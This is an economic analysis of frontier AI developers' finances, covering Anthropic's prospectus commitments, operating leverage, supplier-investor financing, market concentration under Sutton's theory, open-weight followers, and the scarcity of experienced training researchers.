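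How fast profit falls also depends on what rivals do. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. If every developer paused, existing models would keep their value for longer. A company that paused alone would benefit much less, because its rivals' new models would keep reducing what customers will pay for its current one.

### Whether growth will slow

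Costs can't keep growing at this rate for long. If they grow 3.4 times a year, a $1.5 billion run in 2026 becomes a $190 billion run in 2030. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware outright for earlier models cost at least ten times as much as the training run. If that still holds in 2030, the hardware would cost about $2 trillion or more, while Epoch AI puts all capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if training compute grows fivefold a year until 2030, training runs would use roughly 3,000 times today's compute.

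The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, half the rate for training runs. At these rates, if a training run needed 1% of new supply this year, its successor would need 2% next year, and a run six years from now would need 64%. Power and construction also limit supply, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of about 2.2 times a year. Memory is another possible bottleneck. Epoch AI found that it now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, so a shortage would raise the price of nearly every chip.

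Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that reinforcement learning produced large gains cheaply only because it started from a small share of training compute. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 9% to the cost of a run if it initially takes 1% of the compute, but makes the run 5.5 times as expensive if it initially takes half.

There are counterarguments to each of these points. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier models, so their developers could take a larger share of it. They can also train for longer or spread a run over several sites. Software improvements also allow more work to be done on the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion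 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Reinforcement learning may also become more efficient, particularly if AI systems take over more of the research.

These replies make a sudden stop unlikely, but they don't remove the gap between fivefold growth in training runs and 2.5-fold growth in supply. Developers can cover that gap by using a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a few years at most. The growth of training runs may already have slowed, since no larger run was publicly known a year after Grok 4, but this is weak evidence because so little is published.

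Training costs would still rise quickly if growth in compute slowed. If training compute grew only as fast as supply, at 2.5 times a year, and chips' performance per dollar kept improving 1.49 times a year, costs would rise 1.7 times a year and double every 16 months. If shortages stopped performance per dollar from improving, costs would rise 2.5 times a year, and developers would get half as much growth in compute as they do now.

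## Spending commitments and uncertain revenue

Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Its October prospectus listed contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require it to pay at least $269 billion over the coming years, regardless of how much computing it uses.

Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less than it has committed to spend. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about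 $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. That is about 15% of the payments, almost all for computing, that Anthropic must make in the year from October 2026. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, but for now it depends on purchases that customers have not committed to make. It told investors in the prospectus that it must "grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

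### How a small shortfall becomes a loss

Operating leverage is the degree to which fixed costs magnify the effect of a change in revenue on profit:

operating leverage = (revenue − costs that vary with sales) ÷ operating profit

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue this year and expects $30 billion next year. It signs contracts that commit it to spending $20 billion next year, mostly on compute. Its other costs, such as fees to companies that resell its models, equal 20% of revenue.

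| Next year's revenue | Costs that vary with sales | Fixed costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (triples, as planned) | $6 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion profit |
| $25 billion (grows 2.5 times) | $5 billion | $20 billion | Zero |
| $20 billion (doubles) | $4 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion loss |

Because of fixed costs, operating leverage at the planned revenue is 24 ÷ 4, or 6, so each 1% shortfall in revenue cuts profit by 6%. Revenue 17% below plan would wipe out the profit, even though it would still be two and a half times the previous year's. Errors this large are easy to make when forecasting fast growth, whereas a business that expected to grow by 10% would have to shrink by about 8% to miss its plan by as much.

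The developer can also commit to too little compute. If demand quadrupled, it would have to turn customers away or buy more capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the 2025 total. The first-quarter figures below are half-year figures minus second-quarter figures.

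| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | 160% | $5.2 billion loss in the first nine months |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $3.3 billion | about 71% | $1.67 billion loss |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | $567 million loss |

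Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, but the company went from its first operating profit to an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from its amended prospectus. Anthropic had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

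Anthropic has not published how much extra it paid for the short-term compute, but a premium of only 13% would equal the whole operating loss. To the extent that compute caused the loss, Anthropic had ordered too little of it, whereas Amodei said that ordering too much could bankrupt the company. Anthropic expects to use even more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A developer in this position has a good commercial reason to sign larger long-term contracts, which increase its operating leverage.

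The company's preferred measure, adjusted operating income, excludes about $3.1 billion of third-quarter costs. It rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Both measures are sensitive to small changes. An entrepreneur quoted by Observer calculated that about 4% more revenue, at no extra cost, would have eliminated the operating loss for the first nine months.

Anthropic's net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, those shares are worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss. No cash leaves the company, though its other shareholders will own a smaller part of it if the investor makes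 the swap. The recorded loss grows when investors think the company is doing well. Most of the remaining $10 billion also arose outside operations, so the net loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

In the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total covers agreements in place on 30 September and others signed afterwards. Eight days later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion. Purchase commitments made up $313.8 billion of the original $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review (2026), compared with about $55 billion at the end of 2025.

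Anthropic's largest commitments by supplier are about $161 billion of equipment leases linked to the chip designer Broadcom, $121.3 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $110 billion for Amazon. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount, mainly for Google's chips but also for AMD's.

Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. Reuters reported that about 80% of the spending in an earlier draft of the prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That draft covered at least $518 billion, so the share may have changed. Hill's *Anthropic is paying Elon Musk’s SpaceX $15 billion a year for compute* reported that when Anthropic first agreed in May to rent computing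 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Some agreements are also conditional, for instance on how much capacity the supplier delivers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of its spending commitments before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That leaves $377.7 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year. Tom's Hardware used a different method and got a similar figure, estimating that the five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. The other half of the $895.4 billion total falls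 between 2031 and 2045.

### How much revenue the commitments require

The revenue that Anthropic needs depends on how much of each dollar is left for compute:

revenue needed = yearly commitments ÷ (1 − other costs as a share of revenue − profit margin)

Costs other than compute were about 44% of revenue in the second quarter and 45% in the third (33% without the donation charges). The table assumes 40%. It also assumes that the commitments cover all of Anthropic's compute and that Anthropic pays for each year's compute from that year's revenue.

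| Period | Commitments per year | Revenue to break even | Revenue for a 10% margin | Revenue for a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $116 billion | $140 billion | $175 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | $194 billion | $232 billion | $291 billion |

Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, likewise concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic would need only $78 billion of revenue a year to break even if the $895.4 billion in payments were spread evenly to 2045, but they are not. Anthropic also left some sums out of its total. Paying them between 2028 and 2031 would add roughly $40 billion a year, and the company would need another $80 billion of annual revenue to keep a 10% margin.

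Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. Anthropic has to increase its revenue by about 23% every quarter to break even in the first of these periods, and by about 31% to earn a 10% margin. Both rates are well below the 47% it achieved in the third quarter. For the later period, growth of about 50% a year from the third quarter of 2026 would be roughly enough to break even.

Anthropic's usage-based customers spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as the same customers had a year earlier. But the company's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it has told investors to expect further slowing. If revenue grew by only 10% a quarter over the next year, it would reach about $87 billion, more than in any previous year, but Anthropic would still lose about $18 billion.

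New capacity can also arrive before the customers who will use it. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, told Yahoo Finance that Anthropic might return to profit for a quarter or two and then lose money again, Hindustan Times reported.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, while Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion from suppliers through convertible notes. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) attributes $42 billion of this potential financing to Broadcom, $20 billion to Google and $15 billion to Amazon.

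A deal from November 2025 shows why critics call such financing circular. Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, some of it on Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Anthropic could therefore pay for up to half of its order with the suppliers' own money. Microsoft would book the payments as revenue, and Nvidia would book revenue from the chips Microsoft bought to provide the service.

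Critics worry that this makes demand for computing look stronger than it is. Suppliers can also report profits when their stakes rise in value. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would lose both a customer and an investment. Google would be badly exposed because Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of its contracted future cloud revenue, according to Computing's *Anthropic commits to $200bn spending on Google Cloud over five years*.

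The usual defence is that the end customers are real. In *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, Ojha argues that Anthropic limits use of its coding tool because demand exceeds what it can supply, and that cloud companies could not invent such demand.

Anthropic's accounts support this defence more for 2026 than for 2025. In 2025, compute cost $2.7 billion more than customers paid, so investors' money covered part of the bill. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid $33.2 billion and compute cost $18.8 billion. Cloud companies are among those customers, and 48% of first-half sales went through their marketplaces, where they mostly pass on payments from other businesses. Current demand is therefore enough to pay for current compute. But most of the commitments depend on customers wanting several times as much in 2029, and current demand doesn't guarantee that they will.

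Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk that demand will disappoint. In one deal, a separate company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and would then cover the senior lenders' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion, according to Epoch AI. Lenders of the $4.5 billion junior portion, who earn 8.5% interest, have no such protection.

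Suppliers that also invest in Anthropic can relieve financial pressure on it or add to it. If Anthropic can't pay for a contract, a supplier that owns part of the company has a reason to renegotiate, since bankruptcy would reduce both the supplier's revenue and the value of its stake. Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). That is more than the $110 billion Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. But the remaining $20 billion of Google's investment depends on performance targets. If those include revenue, a slower release schedule could reduce Anthropic's funding as well as its sales.

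### Whether cash or future obligations bind

The best evidence against an immediate cash shortage is that Anthropic had used little of its investors' money. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to prospectus figures quoted by the newsletter thezvi. Since its founding, it had spent $9.4 billion more than it received from customers and other sources, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion.

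Anthropic still held about $132 billion at the end of September. The share sale in November added $79.4 billion before fees, based on the price and number of shares that Anthropic (2026) announced. The total, about $211 billion, is three times the commitments due in the first year. The company also has a $15 billion bank credit line and can still issue convertible notes to suppliers.

Even if growth stopped, this money would last until early 2030, assuming revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year, other costs stay at 40% of revenue, and Anthropic pays its commitments but buys no other compute. Anthropic would use about $29 billion of it in the first year and $76 billion a year after that. The money could run out sooner if prices fell or contracts were cancelled, and could last longer if Anthropic renegotiated its commitments or leased spare capacity to other companies.

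A delayed release would cost much less. If Anthropic's revenue grew 23% a quarter, the company would just break even in the year to September 2027. If holding back a model eliminated one quarter of that growth, revenue for the year would fall from $117 billion to $95 billion, and the operating result would be about $13 billion worse. That is a large loss, but it is about 6% of the $211 billion. Losing a full quarter of growth is also a severe assumption, because existing models would probably keep attracting some new customers during the delay.

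Anthropic could therefore afford to hold back a model in 2026 or 2027, but its future obligations affect its decisions long before its cash would run out. It has to choose now how much compute to order for 2028, and lenders and investors will judge early whether it can pay. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could survive for years, but it would struggle to justify its next orders and might fall behind rivals that kept ordering.

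OpenAI appears to have less room. According to press reports, it plans to spend $856 billion on compute through 2030 and expects its cash burn, or business payments minus business receipts, to total about $280 billion by then. These are reported plans rather than published obligations, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's commitments. If both figures cover the same years, OpenAI expects customers to pay for at least $576 billion of that compute. Over the five years from 2026, that would be $115 billion a year, nearly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

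Only some of OpenAI's contracts are public. The cloud company CoreWeave (2025), for instance, put OpenAI's commitments to it at up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the roughly $11 billion it collected in November would last about three months if the loss were all cash. OpenAI needs outside money much sooner than Anthropic does, so disappointing investors would hurt it more.

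## Which companies can afford to compete

A barrier to entry is anything that keeps newcomers out of a market even though the companies already in it are doing well. Cost is the obvious barrier in frontier AI, but it can be prohibitive in several ways, and each keeps out different companies.

The cost of training a model is fixed, however many customers the developer serves. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with a million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while one with a hundred million needs only $10 from each. High fixed costs therefore favour companies that already have a large market or can get one quickly.

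Sunk costs are spending that a company can't recover if it leaves the market, and they deter newcomers because they make failure more expensive. Suppose a newcomer buys $1 billion of chips and gives up after a year. If the chips lose value at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, it can resell them for 72% of what it paid, losing $280 million. If it had instead spent the $1 billion renting chips for experiments that failed, it would have lost all of it.

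Incumbents' privileged access to chips or power can keep out even a well-funded newcomer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Google can partly avoid this bottleneck because it designs its own chips. Developers that ordered capacity years ago will get it before a newcomer that orders today.

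A market with few companies can still be competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that efficient companies may win a larger share of the market. Korinek and Vipra report that in November 2024, users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred the top model's only 55% of the time, and that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

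### Why a growing market may not make room for more companies

A growing market normally attracts new companies because it can cover more companies' fixed costs. In *Sunk costs and market structure*, the economist John Sutton (1991) explained why this often fails to happen. He distinguished exogenous sunk costs, which technology sets at roughly the same level for everyone, from endogenous ones, such as advertising and research, which companies choose. If spending more on quality wins customers, a larger market makes each extra dollar of that spending more valuable, so existing companies raise their budgets and a newcomer has to match them.

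A simple version of the model shows the difference. Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product and N identical companies compete by choosing how much to sell. Each then earns S/N² before paying its fixed costs. If every company has to pay the same fixed cost F, companies keep entering until S/N² has fallen to F, which gives

N = √(S ÷ F)

Now let companies choose their quality, and suppose that doubling it multiplies the fixed cost by 2^β. Each company raises quality until a further improvement would cost more than it earns, and companies enter until none makes a profit. The result is

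N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

In this equation, the number of companies that survive, N, does not depend on market size. If β is 4, meaning that doubling quality multiplies the cost by 16, N is about 3.7, so three companies survive.

| Customer spending | Companies if each must pay $5 billion | Companies if they choose their spending (β = 4) | Spending per company in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 4 | 3 | $5.9 billion |
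| $320 billion | 8 | 3 | $23.7 billion |
| $1,280 billion | 16 | 3 | $94.8 billion |

More companies can survive in the market when improving quality costs more. If doubling quality cost 256 times as much, five companies would survive, because each would gain less by outspending its rivals. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*, a review of Sutton's later book on technology, describes "alpha", a related measure of how much a company can benefit from its research spending.

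Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) later found support for most of his predictions across a wider range of industries. Symeonidis found that larger British manufacturing markets were less concentrated where sunk costs were exogenous, but that this relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research. The theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, so a market can be more concentrated than that minimum.

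Sutton's theory predicts that rising AI revenue will mostly pay for larger research budgets at the companies already competing. So far that looks roughly right. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic now take in about nine times that in a quarter. Anthropic now spends more than twenty times as much on compute in a quarter as it did in all of 2023. Yet the four developers that Korinek and Vipra ranked highest in November 2024 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic) are still the main American ones, though Meta has recently joined them. This is weak support, because the theory describes a market in which companies cover their costs, and investors are still paying for some of these companies' losses. The market may prove too small for all of them.

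Korinek and Vipra worry about a more extreme outcome, a natural monopoly, in which one company can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could. They argue that as the cost of a leading model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. A larger market can support more, and they consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. Sutton's theory implies that the two are linked, since developers spend more partly because they expect a larger market. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that could upset this balance, in which a developer with better models uses them to speed up its own research and may pull further ahead with each generation.

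In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original version, and there was little sign of a monopoly.

### Start-ups that stopped and companies with larger backers

Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI were American start-ups that trained their own large models. All three gave up independent frontier work in 2024 through license-and-hire deals, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company.

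| Start-up | Raised before the deal | Larger company | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million |
| Adept | about $415 million | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | Google, August 2024 | about $2.7 billion |

The Inflection payment is from Korinek and Vipra, and the other sums are from press reports and company announcements of the time. The table does not show investors' returns, because a start-up may have had unspent cash and the payment may have covered more than the investors' shares.

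Korinek and Vipra think that the shrinking number of developers the market could support played an important part in these deals. Adept gave a similar explanation, saying that continuing with its plan would have required a lot of attention to raising money for its models. The Character.AI deal fits this explanation less well. Google paid about fourteen times what the start-up had raised, and got back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The price probably reflected the value of a few researchers more than the cost of chips.

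xAI had more money and got further. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and Korinek and Vipra found its Grok-2 model among the top three within 17 months. They concluded that the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". But xAI didn't remain a stand-alone company, and since its merger with SpaceX in February 2026 it has been able to draw on the income and credit of a much larger group. In October, SpaceX announced that an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to it, with principal payments of about $40 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). The merger doesn't prove that xAI had run out of other options, since Musk controlled both companies.

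Meta has advertising profits but has also started to seek money from investors. On 26 October it announced plans to raise up to $95 billion, its largest share sale, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). It planned to raise about $35 billion immediately by selling common and preferred stock. It could sell the other $60 billion gradually on the market after its new Class C shares start trading in early 2027, but had not settled the timing or terms. The full $95 billion would cover about eight months of capital spending at the rate Meta forecasts for 2026.

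Meta has also committed to about $825 billion of future spending, not far below Anthropic's $900.9 billion, though some of Meta's spending is for its other businesses. Meta is in a safer position because advertising still covers most of its costs. At the end of September it had $82.5 billion in cash and securities and slightly less in long-term debt. It could also raise money by selling Class C shares, which carry no votes and so wouldn't weaken chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's control.

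### Developers with less money

Mistral raised €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, the full €1.7 billion would last less than three weeks, and the $15 billion that DeepSeek was reportedly raising in October would last about four and a half months.

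Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised about $560 million from its Hong Kong listing, and MiniMax raised about $620 million from its own. Z.ai had a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) in the first half of 2025, according to The Politic's *The Problem of AI Profitability in the U.S. and China*. At that rate, the money Z.ai raised would cover about ten months of losses.

None of these companies could pay for as many experiments and final runs as Anthropic or OpenAI, but they may still be able to produce a good model a few months later.

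### How closely the followers follow

Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, which corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch AI index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The margins of error for the three scores overlap, so the lag of any one model is uncertain.

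Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which had come out six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's training compute. At Grok 4's cost per unit of compute, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost less than $6 million. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, this excludes experiments. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5's final run was far cheaper.

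Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs are not a barrier to competition, because existing models keep getting cheaper to match and a competitor willing to be about six months late can avoid most of the expense. They accept that having the best model in the world, even briefly, requires enormous training runs. Their argument is convincing about entering the market as a follower, but much less so about entering at the frontier.

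Economic theory gives them some support. Senyuta and Zigic's *Managing Spillovers* adds research spillovers, the benefits one company gets from another's research, to Sutton's model. When spillovers are large enough, the minimum level of concentration falls to zero, so a growing market can support any number of companies. AI developers benefit from spillovers when they use published methods or train on a rival's answers. If leaders share less of their research or stop others from copying their models' answers, the gap between leaders and their rivals could widen.

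The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although the researchers described their data as imperfect. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Customers who need only those tasks may not care how far the models trail on others.

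Some followers came from outside the AI industry. The phone maker Xiaomi has released open-weight models called MiMo since April 2025. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), according to Fortune (2026). These companies show that a well-funded newcomer can train its own models without years of experience at the frontier. Xiaomi had revenue of about $50 billion in 2024.

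### Following is easier than earning a return

A developer can stay close to the leaders without earning nearly as much. Fortune reported that in mid-July 2026 Chinese companies made the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models from different companies. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two measures cover different customers, and programmers on OpenRouter can easily switch to a lower-priced model. Chinese models are also much cheaper, so heavy use brings in less money.

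Followers also reduce what the leaders can earn. In the earlier example, a model costs $1.5 billion to train and brings in $250 million a month after running costs. If an equally good and much cheaper model appears after four months, the leader has recovered only $1 billion of the training cost. If it appears after eight months, the leader has made a profit of $500 million. Customers don't all leave at once, because changing suppliers takes work and some companies avoid Chinese models. But a shorter lag gives the leader a stronger reason to have the next model ready.

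Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues, very thin profit margins and no monopoly power. Customers would benefit, but leading developers would have little profit to fund research or cover the cost of a delayed release. Low-cost followers therefore make it less likely that high costs keep competitors out, and more likely that those costs put pressure on the leading companies.

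### What capital does not decide

Access to capital largely determines which companies can attempt a frontier-sized training run, keep paying for the experiments around it, and survive a failed model, but it doesn't ensure good research. Meta had ample money in 2023, but Korinek and Vipra describe it as a latecomer whose first Llama model was clearly below the frontier. Llama 3.1 still ranked below the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic in November 2024, and Meta spent heavily to recruit researchers in 2025.

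Data can be an advantage that newcomers cannot easily buy. Google has YouTube, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and xAI can train on posts from X, Musk's social network. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Goldstein and Salib reply that such stores of text matter less now that developers rely on reinforcement learning, which needs well-designed practice tasks. Designing these tasks still takes money and skilled staff, so the advantage may move from companies with the most users to those with the best engineers.

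Distribution can matter as much as quality. Google and Microsoft put AI into office software that people already use, whereas a start-up has to persuade each customer to try something new. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69% of the generative AI market, according to Korinek and Vipra. China may have a different route to customers through its factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models spread quickly through Chinese manufacturing, logistics and robotics, and that their use generates real-world data that foreign competitors would struggle to collect.

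American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy even when they have the money. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that the companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Meituan claims to have trained its model entirely on Chinese-made processors. If that is true, the controls did not stop a rich company from training a very large model, but it is unclear from the claim how much more time, power or money the run took than it would have on Nvidia's chips.

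## Why specialist researchers are scarce and highly paid

A developer with enough money to buy tens of thousands of chips may still struggle to hire people who already know how to train a model on them. There is no general shortage of AI or computer science graduates. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), which an investment firm compiled from career data, found that twelve large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. Graduates of the top American computer science programmes in 2025 were 45% less likely to join one of these companies than those who graduated in 2022. Yet the share of engineers who specialise in AI and machine learning has grown by 39% since late 2022.

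The researchers in short supply are those who have helped run the largest training projects. They have had to judge which results from small experiments would hold at full size, and whether to stop a faulty run that was costing millions of dollars a day. Universities can teach the mathematics, but they can't provide 50,000 chips for students to practise on. Only a handful of companies can, and each carries out few such runs. The number of experienced researchers therefore grows slowly however much employers offer, and in the short term higher pay mostly moves them from one developer to another.

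### How many there are and where they go

Nobody knows how many people have this experience. The British data company Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies in August 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. That is a generous upper limit for those companies, though Zeki relied on public information and may have missed some people. If each of the five main American developers had as many people as the 941 named on the Gemini Ultra paper, the total would be about 4,700, and many of them would know only one part of the work. In an interview quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Mark Zuckerberg described a much smaller group when he spoke of getting the "50 or 70 or whatever it is, top researchers".

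Zeki also compared how many people each developer hired and lost.

| Developer | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if many people leave. But if Anthropic and OpenAI grew at their average rates in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of the research staff it had at the start of the year and OpenAI about 21%, so growth doesn't explain the whole difference.

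In 2023, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hired about twelve people for every one it lost. Until recently, it also retained new hires well. Fortune (2025) reported that it had kept 78% of the employees it hired over two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

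Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including cash-heavy offers, shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. That frustration supports the claim that developers who fall behind also lose staff, which makes it harder to catch up. However, some researchers were unhappy because DeepMind had moved from open-ended science towards improving and selling Gemini, so a developer that rushes out products to keep some researchers can drive away others.

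*Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that the most technically important people rarely stay long anywhere, so every frontier developer keeps gaining new staff and losing knowledge of how its own systems work. Investors may have reason to watch these moves, because *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that a company's place in the network of job changes gives information about its later market value that the size of its AI workforce does not. The finding doesn't establish causation, since a company with good prospects attracts both researchers and investors.

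### What a researcher is worth to an employer

One way to estimate the most that an employer should pay is to ask how much compute the researcher could save:

value of a researcher ≤ efficiency gain × compute budget

Suppose a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1% less compute. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute, the idea is worth up to $100 million a year, because the developer could buy the extra compute for that amount instead. For a developer with a budget of $100 million, the same idea is worth only $1 million a year. The largest spenders can therefore outbid everyone else for the same person, and the most they should pay rises with their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a 1% gain would be worth four times as much to the company next year.

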